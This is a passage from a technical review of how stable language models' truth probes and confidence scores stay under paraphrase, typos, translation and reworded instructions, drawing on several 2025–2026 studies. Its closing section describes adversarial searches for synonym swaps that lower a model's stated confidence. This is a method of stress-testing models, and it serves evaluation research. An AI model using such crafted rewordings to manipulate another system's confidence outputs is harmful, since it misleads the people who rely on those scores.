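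| Wordings | Largest possible spread, dividing by $M$ | Largest possible spread, dividing by $M-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

On this account, the cases at 0.7 are facts for which the filter left only two wordings, one scored near 0 and the other near 1. Such facts should be rare, and there are few cases at 0.7.

Alternatively, the plot may use a different scale. It shows a "normalized" score, and the documentation that Mahaut and colleagues published with their code mentions a "normalized standard deviation" without defining it. Stretching the scores to run from 0 to 1 would leave the limit at 0.5, but dividing each fact's standard deviation by its mean score would remove the limit. The code doesn't show which explanation is right either, because it uses both pandas, which divides by $M-1$ by default, and NumPy, which divides by $M$ by default.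 Two wordings is the more likely explanation because the limit for two is almost exactly the value in the plot. If so, a spread of 0.7 is no worse than a spread of 0.5 over eight wordings, since both describe a score that swings across the whole scale.

### Base and instruction-tuned versions

Falcon-7B-instruct had the least stable scores of the eight models, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, apparently the base version, had the most stable. This is very weak evidence about the effect of instruction tuning, because the two models also differ in family and training data. Part of Falcon-7B-instruct's instability may also come from a weaker probe. On the original statements, its probe had an AUPRC of about 0.87, the lowest among the seven models with a published comparison, while the Mistral probe had 0.93. A low spread is not necessarily good either, since a probe that gave every statement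 the same score would have a spread of zero.

A fairer test compares two versions of the same model. Mahaut and colleagues published figures for this comparison using translations of the same statements, but not using paraphrases. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's scores for the English statements and its scores for their translations.

| Model | French, base | French, tuned | Polish, base | Polish, tuned |
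|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The tuned versions of the two small models agree less across languages than the untuned versions, while the tuned version of the large model agrees slightly more. With only three pairs and no margins of error, this is weak evidence at most. Agreement differs much more between the small and large Falcon models, particularly for Polish.

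### Noise, odd word order and unfamiliar text

Paraphrases like those of Michie Mee's profession are still ordinary English. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, moved further away from the text that models see in training. They altered true and false statements in these ways:

- typos, from one to five random character edits
- stray punctuation marks every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters
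- inverted word order in the manner of the film character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have")
- machine translation into French and Spanish
- negation, which reverses the truth value.

Haller and colleagues acknowledge that few users write like this. They used artificial changes because natural paraphrases that keep the meaning and are unfamiliar enough are hard to generate automatically. Some of the noise may also change the meaning, since a single wrong digit can make a correct date incorrect.

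To put the changes on a common scale, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$ it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl\{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\Bigr\}$$

Perplexity equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a statement whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. Haller and colleagues checked the measure with OLMo, a model whose training data is public. Over the altered versions of one dataset, average perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with how often the statements' six-token sequences appeared in the training data, which means that wordings with higher perplexity tended to be rarer in that data.

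Haller and colleagues tested ten models using three scores. Two came from trained probes, one linear and one a small non-linear network, which took as input the activations at the last token of the statement. The third was P(True), with six solved examples in the prompt. The researchers trained new probes for each altered version of a dataset and tested them on other statements with the same alteration.

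With Llama 3.1 8B and the simplest dataset, called True-False, all three scores had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements. All three fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as the slope of a straight line fitted to AUROC against average perplexity, so a more negative number means a faster loss. These are the slopes for the non-linear probe:

| Model | True-False (simple facts) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | OpenBookQA (school science) | MMLU (exam questions) |
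|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.78 | −0.44 | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 7B base | −1.45 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 7B instruct | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
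| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that the internal representation of truth degrades in every model and on every dataset. The table supports this for the Llama and OLMo models, but for Gemma 3 4B all four slopes are within about one standard error of zero. Instruction tuning made no visible difference to the probe in OLMo 7B, the only model that allows the comparison, where the base and tuned versions gave nearly identical results.

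The sizes of the slopes need more caution than their signs. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardized, but a standardized slope with a single predictor cannot be steeper than −1, and several of these are. The values would make sense as the change in AUROC, in percentage points, per unit of perplexity. In that case, each slope also depends on the model's usual perplexity. Suppose the same noise doubles perplexity from 5 to 10 in one model and from 20 to 40 in another, and lowers AUROC by 10 points in both. The first model's slope is −2 and the second's is −0.5.

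This may also explain why topics with more familiar wording were no more robust, which surprised Haller and colleagues. Among the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B had its steepest slope on professional medicine (−2.25), which also had the lowest average perplexity (4.99). At the other end, virology had a slope of −0.05, but its AUROC started at only 0.59 and could not fall far.

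The decline extends to facts that the model had learned. When Haller and colleagues kept only the exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, AUROC was higher but fell at least as fast. The slope steepened from −0.53 to −0.67 for the non-linear probe and from −0.59 to −0.67 for P(True).

### Does the probe fail, or the knowledge?

A probe is a classifier separate from the language model. It may have learned a feature that correlates with truth only in its training sentences, so it may fail on a new wording even though the model's own representation of the fact has not changed. This objection applies fully to the probes of Mahaut and colleagues because their training data contained no paraphrases.

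Frozen probes can fail when the wording changes. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a linear classifier trained on original questions had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions in the original wording, but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases. This held for five model architectures, and for synonym swaps as much as for restructured sentences. It is an extreme case because the models were deliberately trained to give wrong answers, and the test had only 106 questions per type of paraphrase. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a much milder loss. Probes trained on original answers reached an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, 7.2% lower than before the rewording. However, the rewording only added a phrase such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" before the same answer.

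Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, distinguished between a probe failing to transfer and the information it reads being absent. They tested changes of dataset, which are larger than paraphrases, and scored probes on a ranking scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With Llama 3.1 8B and short answers, a middle-layer probe scored 0.63 when trained on the test dataset's own training questions and 0.26 when trained on a single other dataset for the same task. Linear probes trained and tested within each dataset still did well, so the information about correctness was present for both datasets, but in a form that a probe trained on another dataset could not use well.

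Haller and colleagues avoid the simplest version of the objection by training new probes on the altered text. If a probe trained on thousands of typos still cannot separate true statements from false ones, unfamiliar style does not explain the failure. But with retraining, both the activations and the classifier change, so either could explain a difference in results. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends scoring one frozen probe under all conditions and reporting its results beside those of the retrained probes before attributing any difference to the model's representations. Neither Mahaut and colleagues nor Haller and colleagues report both frozen and retrained probes for the same paraphrases.

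A retrained probe can also miss information that is present in the activations. Random typos make the training examples more varied, so a classifier may need more examples to find the same pattern. Haller and colleagues picked the best layer using the unaltered statements and kept it for the altered ones. They also took activations only from the last token, and an inverted sentence ends with a different word.

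### What P(True) adds

P(True) needs no trained classifier, so a fall in its AUROC cannot be the fault of one. The slopes for the True-False dataset allow a direct comparison on the same statements:

| Model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
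| OLMo 2 7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 7B base | −0.79 | −1.45 | −0.07 |

In the smaller Llama models and both OLMo 2 models, P(True) declines at least as fast as the probes do. This is the best evidence that the models themselves, and not just the probes, get worse at telling true statements from false ones when the text is noisy or strange.

In Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, the probes lost AUROC about three to four times as fast as P(True). On the exam questions, the non-linear probe's slope was −5.30, against −0.92 for P(True). These slopes are directly comparable because both use the same perplexity scale. P(True) is computed from the model's activations, so the information behind its better verdicts must still have been in the model, and the probes failed to extract it. Much of the apparent collapse in the largest model is therefore probably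 a failure of probing. If so, the steep slopes in the earlier table are poor evidence that larger models store facts less robustly. Measured by P(True), the 70B model is the most stable of these three Llama models.

P(True) is also limited because a score near chance cannot fall much. This may be why it looks so stable for the base version of OLMo 7B. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for a similar reason, since its AUROC on the unaltered statements was only 0.59.

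The methods differ most clearly on negated statements. Negation left the AUROC of both retrained probes unchanged but lowered that of P(True), although negated statements were no less predictable for the model than the originals. Earlier researchers had found that frozen probes fail on negated statements. Haller and colleagues infer that those failures came from the probes and that negation leaves the underlying representation intact.

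That inference may be too strong, because a probe doesn't have to represent negation when every statement in its training and test sets is negated. For "Paris is not a city in France", it can detect that Paris and France belong together, as it would for the positive sentence, and learn that this now means "false". A stable AUROC therefore shows that the fact is still readable, but not that the model has combined it with the "not". P(True), the score that fell, requires that combination. A test that mixed positive and negated statements would show whether the model has made it.

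### Translation as rewording

Translation is the most drastic rewording in either experiment, because it replaces nearly every word but keeps the fact. Mahaut and colleagues applied their English-trained probes to French and Polish statements without retraining. AUPRC was between 0.73 and 0.91 for French and between 0.61 and 0.91 for Polish, with chance at 0.5, and the models with 40 billion parameters or more were among the best. The poster gives the loss as no more than 0.10, but that cannot be true of every model, because the lowest English score was about 0.87, more than 0.10 above the lowest French and Polish scores. An English-trained probe could work on Polish only if the model's internal representation of truth was partly shared between the two languages.

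Haller and colleagues got a less encouraging result with Llama 3.1 8B. Translation did not measurably raise perplexity, but it lowered the non-linear probe's AUROC more than other changes with similar perplexity did. Unfamiliar wording therefore cannot fully explain the losses in AUROC.

The newest evidence suggests that when a claim is put in another language, much of the loss in a model's ability to tell true from false occurs between its internal representation and its verdict. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) tested eight tuned models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. They scored each claim by how much more likely the model was to answer TRUE than FALSE, which ranks claims as P(True) does when only those two words count. Llama-3B had an AUROC of 0.857 in English but 0.523 in Arabic, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.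 A linear probe on the same model's activations still reached 0.871 in Arabic.

Across all the models, English led by an average of 0.046 in AUROC. By comparing probe and verdict within each language, Ahmad and colleagues attribute 0.026 to weaker representation of the facts outside English and 0.021 to less efficient conversion of that representation into a verdict. (The parts add up to 0.047 because of rounding.) These results don't support the objection that the probe fails while the knowledge is stable, because the probe's performance dropped fairly little outside English and that of the model's own verdict dropped more.

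Ahmad and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. In English, true and false claims differ along some direction in the model's activations, and the model's verdict depends on that direction. In Arabic, they may differ just as clearly along another direction, which a probe can find but the model's output layer mostly doesn't use. To test this, they used 750 claims in both languages to calculate the shift and rotation that best moved the Arabic activations onto the English ones. They used truth labels to choose the layers, but not to calculate the shift and rotation. A rotation cannot add information about a claim, so any improvement must come from information already in the activations.

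Applying the correction at up to three layers raised AUROC from 0.523 to 0.841 for Llama-3B in Arabic and from 0.646 to 0.896 for Mistral-7B in Portuguese. The corrected Portuguese score is higher than Mistral-7B's uncorrected English score of 0.834, so the correction must do more than remove a penalty for the language.

Haller and colleagues also retrained their probes on translated text, so their larger losses need another explanation. A plausible one is where the probes were applied. Haller and colleagues probed the last token of a bare statement, at a layer chosen for English. Ahmad and colleagues chose layers separately for each language and probed the point where the model is about to answer TRUE or FALSE, after it has processed the request for a verdict. The two studies also used different models, claims and translations.

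Averages over claims again hide reversed verdicts on individual claims. Of the claims that the models judged correctly in English, they misjudged 15.7% in another language. The correction reduced this to 12.3%.

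## Ten confidence methods under reworded instructions

Confidence scores are hard to compare when each is tested on different models and questions. Xia and colleagues ran ten methods under the same conditions, on questions that the models had to answer themselves. The eleven models, all from 2024 and 2025, are OpenAI's GPT-4o and ten open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters from the OLMo, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The test used 1,000 questions from each of four sets with short factual answers: Natural Questions (real search queries), TriviaQA, SciQ (school science) and PopQA (facts about famous and obscure subjects).

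Only the instruction was reworded, in ten versions, while the question stayed the same. Five versions begin with "Answer the question" and five with "Provide an answer", and all ten are requests for a brief answer, for example "Answer the question with minimal words". This range is narrow, and Kim and Kang found relatively small shifts in token probability between wordings of this kind.

Xia and colleagues also left out any instruction that changed the meaning of the answer. On average they kept 88% of the instructions per question on TriviaQA, 86% on SciQ, 70% on Natural Questions and 64% on PopQA. So on PopQA, more than a third of the instructions changed the meaning of the model's answer, even though the question was the same and the model always output the most likely token.

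The published figures leave out these changed answers, so they understate the total movement, most of all on PopQA. A spread over six wordings is also about 5% smaller than one over ten, simply because it covers fewer wordings.

### The methods

| Method | How it produces a score |
|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | Geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities |
| Boosted probability | A variant that allows for several good tokens sharing the probability |
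| Platt scaling | Sequence likelihood put through an S-shaped curve, with two parameters fitted to correctness labels |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" in a second prompt that contains the question and the answer |
| Stated confidence | A number the model writes after it has answered |
| SAPLMA | Trained probe on the final layer, at the answer's last token |
| P(IK) | Trained probe on the final layer, at the question's last token, before the model answers |
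| Attention score | One statistic of the model's attention at about 70% of its depth, converted to a probability |
| Hidden score | The same idea, using activations instead of attention |
| Calib1 | A separate small language model that reads the question and the answer |

SAPLMA is the probe that Azaria and Mitchell proposed in 2023. Xia and colleagues left out sampled confidence because their evaluation already needs many answers per question, and they included only methods that need only one answer.

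### Robustness

Robustness is 1 minus the average spread over instructions. If $c_{ij}$ is the score for question $i$ under instruction $j$, and $I_i$ is the set of instructions that survived the filter, then

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Std}\bigl(\{c_{ij} : j \in I_i\}\bigr)$$

One TriviaQA question asks which element, named after figures in Greek mythology, has the symbol Ti. Mistral-123B gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions, with these scores:

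| Instruction | Sequence likelihood | Platt scaling | P(True) | SAPLMA | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
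| 8 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Robustness | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

For P(True), the ten scores have a mean of 0.185. Their squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.809, so the spread is $\sqrt{0.0809} = 0.284$ and the robustness is 0.716. Two scores, 0.65 and 0.84, account for four fifths of that sum. If the rows follow the order in which the paper lists its instructions, these scores come from the two instructions that ask for "minimal words".

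(The question contains a slip. It gives 22 as the atomic weight, but 22 is titanium's atomic number. That might explain why the model doubts a correct answer, though not why the doubt comes and goes with the instruction.)

The instruction may affect P(True) only indirectly. As Xia and colleagues describe it, the second prompt contains the question and the proposed answer but not the original instruction. If so, P(True) can change only when the answer's written form changes, for example from "Titanium" to "Titanium." with a full stop. Three identical scores of 0.08 would be consistent with this, but the paper doesn't print the ten answers.

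### Stability and sensitivity

The other two metrics keep the instruction fixed and vary the answer. The model answers each question ten times with some randomness, and GPT-4o groups the answers by meaning. Stability is calculated like robustness, but over the largest group of equivalent answers, $G_i$:

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Std}\bigl(\{c(y) : y \in G_i\}\bigr)$$

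Sensitivity compares that group with the smallest group, $H_i$. Let $D(A,B)$ be the average absolute difference in score over all pairs with one answer from $A$ and one from $B$. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|D(G_i,H_i) - D(G_i,G_i)\bigr|$$

A question about the capital of Cao Wei, an ancient Chinese state, shows the arithmetic. Qwen-14B gave the correct answer, Luoyang, both in Latin letters and in Chinese characters, and sometimes gave a different answer. SAPLMA scored one correct form 0.00 and the other 0.92, and the different answer 0.40. The published values come out if the first form appeared five times and the second twice:

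- The spread of five scores of 0.00 and two of 0.92 is 0.416, for a stability of 0.58 (0.59 in the paper, presumably from unrounded scores).
- The average difference between the groups is (5 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.52) / 7 = 0.434.
- The average difference within the larger group is 20/49 × 0.92 = 0.376, because 20 of its 49 ordered pairs mix the two forms.
- The sensitivity is 0.434 − 0.376 = 0.06.

On this question, P(True) was 1.00 for both correct forms and 0.00 for the different answer, so its stability and sensitivity were both a perfect 1.00. Stated confidence was 0.95 for both correct forms and 0.85 for the different answer, so its stability was also 1.00, but its sensitivity was 0.10.

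Because the sensitivity formula takes an absolute value, a method can get a positive score even when its confidence changes more with spelling than with meaning. Sequence likelihood differed by 0.057 on average within the Luoyang group and by only 0.050 between the groups, and the formula turns the gap of −0.007 into a sensitivity of 0.007. Pure noise gets a positive score for the same reason. In an earlier version of the paper, with nine models, Xia and colleagues included uniform random numbers as a baseline, and these had a sensitivity of 0.091.

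### Results

These are averages over the ten open models, with the least robust method first:

| Method | Robustness, Natural Questions | Robustness, TriviaQA | Sensitivity, TriviaQA | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| P(True) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| P(IK) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
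| Calib1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Hidden score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Attention score | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Boosted probability | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Including SciQ and PopQA changes these results little. Across all four datasets, robustness was 0.94 to 0.95 for sequence likelihood, 0.93 to 0.95 for P(True) and 0.98 to 0.99 for stated confidence. SAPLMA was somewhat more robust on SciQ and PopQA, at 0.89 and 0.92.

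These robustness scores are all high, but even the random baseline scored 0.728, because ten random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average spread of about 0.27. SAPLMA's spread of 0.14 on TriviaQA is about half the baseline's. P(True) and sequence likelihood have spreads of 0.05 to 0.07, about a fifth to a quarter of the baseline's. With seven to nine instructions, a spread of 0.05 means that the highest and lowest scores for a typical question differ by roughly 0.15, if the scores aren't bunched at 0 or 1.

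SAPLMA probably has trouble because it uses only the activations from the answer's last token. Xia and colleagues give the example of a question about a lens that is thicker at its edges than in the middle. With Llama-70B, SAPLMA scored the answer "Concave lens" at 0.07 and "Concave" at 1.00. Mahaut and colleagues used a similar probe when they found large spreads for some paraphrased facts.

GPT-4o, for which only five methods were possible, does not follow the general order. Its P(True) was more robust than its stated confidence (0.976 versus 0.962).

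The stability results are harder to use because the reported figures conflict. On TriviaQA, the paper gives SAPLMA an overall stability of 0.89, but 0.99 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.93 for the reasoning models, and an average can't be lower than both of its parts. The overall robustness and sensitivity figures do agree with the breakdown by model type.

All three metrics depend on GPT-4o's judgement of which answers mean the same thing. The two people who checked a sample of GPT-4o's groupings approved nearly all of them, while GPT-5.5 approved 90.5%. A wrong grouping can include a changed answer in the spread or exclude a valid wording.

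### A compressed score looks robust

Platt scaling has a much smaller spread than sequence likelihood, but it adds no information. It puts the sequence likelihood through a fixed curve, which keeps the answers in the same order and so leaves the AUROC at 0.70. In the titanium example, the curve squeezed a range of 0.79 to 1.00 into 0.68 to 0.73, and robustness rose from 0.93 to 0.99. Multiplying every score by 0.2 would also reduce the spread and raise robustness.

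Sensitivity shrinks by the same means, from 0.20 to 0.05, so a fairer comparison might divide the spread by the sensitivity. Xia and colleagues do not report this ratio, but it follows roughly from their TriviaQA figures. It is about 0.2 for both P(True) and stated confidence, 0.25 for sequence likelihood and 0.6 for SAPLMA. By that measure stated confidence has no advantage over P(True), and SAPLMA is still clearly the worst. (The ratio is crude. It divides a standard deviation by an average difference, and noise adds to the sensitivity.)

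Across methods and models, robustness had a rank correlation of −0.33 with AUROC and −0.47 with sensitivity, so the steadier scores tended to be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Compression can't fully explain this, because it doesn't change AUROC. Robustness had no detectable correlation with the Brier score.

### A score that ignores the answer

Xia and colleagues also tested a better informed score in the simulation where they had given every answer a confidence of 0.5. Each simulated question has a probability $p$ of being answered correctly, with $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score equals $p$, so it reflects how hard the question is but is the same for every answer to that question, right or wrong.

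This score is perfectly calibrated, since a fraction $p$ of the answers with score $p$ are correct. Its Brier score is the average of $p(1-p)$, which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, or 0.17. For AUROC, correct answers come more often from easy questions, so their scores have the density $2p$, and wrong answers have the density $2(1-p)$. The chance that a correct answer scores higher is

$$\int_0^1 2p\,(2p - p^2)\,dp = \tfrac{4}{3} - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

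The simulation gave the same figures, along with a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. An AUROC of 0.83 would be a good result for any real method, but a user could never use this confidence score to choose between two answers to the same question.

P(IK) is such a score, because the probe is applied to the question before the model generates an answer. On PopQA, its AUROC was 0.82 for the instruction-tuned models, with an ECE of 0.08 and a Brier score of 0.16, which almost exactly matches the simulated profile. P(True), which takes the answer into account, had an AUROC of 0.80 there. The attention and hidden scores on TriviaQA are closer to the constant 0.5, with a very low ECE and an AUROC barely above chance.

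Stated confidence is worse than either, because it is poorly calibrated even though it changes little when the instructions are reworded. On PopQA its robustness was 0.98 and its ECE 0.61. A model that always wrote 0.9 and answered 30% of the questions correctly would have a perfect robustness of 1, an ECE of 0.60 and a Brier score of 0.57. The instruction-tuned models came close to this, with an ECE of 0.59 and a Brier score of 0.56.

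The sensitivity of stated confidence was between 0.03 and 0.08 on the four question sets, lower than that of random numbers. It also hardly depended on whether the two answers differed in correctness. Xia and colleagues compared pairs of answer groups that were both right or both wrong with pairs that had one right and one wrong. From the first kind of pair to the second, sensitivity rose from 0.231 to 0.347 for P(True) and from 0.170 to 0.270 for SAPLMA, but only from 0.084 to 0.089 for stated confidence.

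The robustness score can mislead, as a case from the earlier version of the paper shows. Mistral-123B wrongly named Nicole Scherzinger as the winner of season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*. Across reworded instructions, its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.96 and never fell below 0.80, while P(True) averaged 0.07 but once reached 0.50. Stated confidence gets the higher robustness score, 0.93 against 0.85, even though P(True) was right to give the answer low confidence on average.

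Part of the steadiness comes from models using only a few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on three datasets and found that the three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of all responses on the usual scale from 0 to 100. If a model writes 95 for nearly every answer it partly believes, small changes in its internal assessment don't change the number. When the number does change, it may jump, as it did between 0.00 and 1.00 for titanium. In the same experiments, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual scale, relative to how well the model answered.

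### Model size and reasoning

Larger models were somewhat more robust, but not consistently. Xia and colleagues conclude that the effect of size depends strongly on both the method and the model family. The earlier version of the paper gives robustness for individual models, averaged over the four question sets:

| Model | Sequence likelihood | P(True) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.960 |
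| OLMo-13B | 0.909 | 0.953 | 0.969 |
| OLMo-32B | 0.908 | 0.845 | 0.990 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.918 | 0.935 | 0.962 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.940 | 0.957 | 0.979 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.937 | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Llama-70B | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.950 |
| Mistral-123B | 0.821 | 0.929 | 0.957 |

Robustness to rewording differs at least as much between model families as between model sizes. Within the Qwen family, P(True) and stated confidence both get steadier as the models get larger. In OLMo, P(True) is least steady in the largest model. Mistral-123B, the largest model tested, has by far the least robust sequence likelihood, with a spread of 0.18 compared with 0.10 for OLMo-7B.

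The later version adds two reasoning models, Ministral 8B and 14B, and their robustness is close to that of the eight instruction-tuned models. On Natural Questions, P(True) had a robustness of 0.95 in the reasoning models and 0.93 in the others. On SciQ, SAPLMA had a robustness of 0.84 in the reasoning models and 0.91 in the others. Xia and colleagues suspect that short factual questions require little reasoning. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from those of model size and family, since both reasoning models are small and none of the others is a Ministral.

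### Rewording the request for confidence

The stated confidence figures so far come from rewording only the request for an answer. A second request, which asks the model how likely its answer is to be correct, kept the same wording. Because the reworded instructions mostly produced the same answer, the full text of the second request was often nearly identical. Xia and colleagues attribute the high robustness to this. If they are right, much of the 0.98 to 0.99 is closer to a repeat baseline than to a measurement of rewording.

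They therefore also reworded the second request, in seven versions. Three ask for a probability on a scale of 0 to 1, 0 to 100% or 0 to 10. Two replace "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". The last two offer a list of thirteen phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", once as a plain list and once as lettered options. The robustness metric is the same in both experiments:

| Reworded text | Natural Questions | PopQA | SciQ | TriviaQA | Average |
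|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an answer | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| Request for confidence | 0.907 | 0.895 | 0.928 | 0.921 | 0.913 |

The steadiest score in the main results has an average spread of 0.014 there. When the instruction asking for that score is reworded, the average spread is 0.087, about six times as much, which makes it one of the less steady scores.

Some of the 0.087 spread comes from converting phrases to numbers rather than from the rewording itself. A fixed table turns "Almost Certain" into 0.95, so a model that answers 1.0 in all five numerical versions and "Almost Certain" in the other two has a spread of 0.023 from the conversion alone. The request about certainty, as printed, specifies a number between 0 and 10, although the paper describes its scale as 0 to 1. If the request was used as printed, this also adds to the spread.

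Scores correlated better between versions that differed only in the scale or the key word than between versions that used numbers and versions that used phrases, which suggests that switching between numbers and phrases matters most. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had particular trouble with the lettered options. A plain paraphrase probably changes scores less. The paraphrased request in Meyer and colleagues' test implies underlying spreads of about 0.07 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.05 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with about 0.10 for the seven versions.

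Model size has a clearer effect here. In the earlier version of the paper, robustness to a reworded confidence request rose from 0.751 to 0.870 to 0.925 across the three OLMo models, from smallest to largest, and from 0.920 to 0.934 to 0.949 across the three Qwen models. GPT-4o scored 0.945. Most of the gain is among the smallest models, where OLMo-7B had a spread of 0.25, nearly as large as that of random numbers.

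All seven versions ask about "your answer". Changing that to "the answer" can change what the model is rating as well as the wording. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* changed both the phrase and the supposed author of the answer, so the difference in confidence it reports isn't an effect of wording alone.

A small test on newer commercial models seems more reassuring. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, a paper since updated with experiments from August 2026, compared two confidence requests on 100 factual questions. One asked the model to "rate your confidence in the answer between 0 and 1", and the other to "accompany your answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1". The table gives the correlation between the two sets of scores:

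| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Without web search | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| With web search | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Kale concludes that the scores are reasonably stable. The correlations show that questions with a high score under one request tend to have a high score under the other, but a question's score can still change considerably. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions under each request and the correlation is 0.85, the difference between a question's two scores has a standard deviation of $0.2 \times \sqrt{2(1 - 0.85)} = 0.11$.

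Kale also reports no baseline from repeating identical requests, so some of the disagreement might have appeared without any rewording. Each model wrote its answer and its confidence in the same reply, so the second request could also have produced a different answer. Kale does not report the spread or how often the answers matched.

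## Synonym swaps, and rewordings chosen to cause the largest change

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote their rewordings before measuring confidence. Other researchers try many rewordings, measure confidence after each one, and keep those that change it most.

The two approaches can give very different figures for the same model. Suppose the scores for a question follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 over ordinary rewordings. Two wordings picked at random differ by about 0.06 on average, and rises are as common as falls. But the lowest of ten scores is on average 0.08 below the mean, the lowest of a hundred 0.13 below, and the lowest of a thousand 0.16 below. A search that uses earlier results to decide what to try next can find even lower scores.

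Searching for the rewording that changes confidence most is a poor guide to everyday use, where people don't choose their wording for its effect on the score. Such a search can, however, disprove a guarantee. If a developer promises that rewording never moves confidence by more than 0.1, a single shift of 0.3 refutes the promise, however rare such shifts are. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that finding no failures doesn't prove there are none. Rewordings the search missed could cause larger shifts, so the largest shift found is only a lower limit on the worst case.

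### Synonyms chosen to lower stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for synonym swaps that lower stated confidence. They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on 200 multiple-choice or true-or-false questions from each of three datasets: MedMCQA (medical exams), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (general knowledge that takes some inference). They started with the words whose removal lowered confidence most, and kept a synonym only if confidence fell and an automatic check rated the new question as similar enough to the old one.

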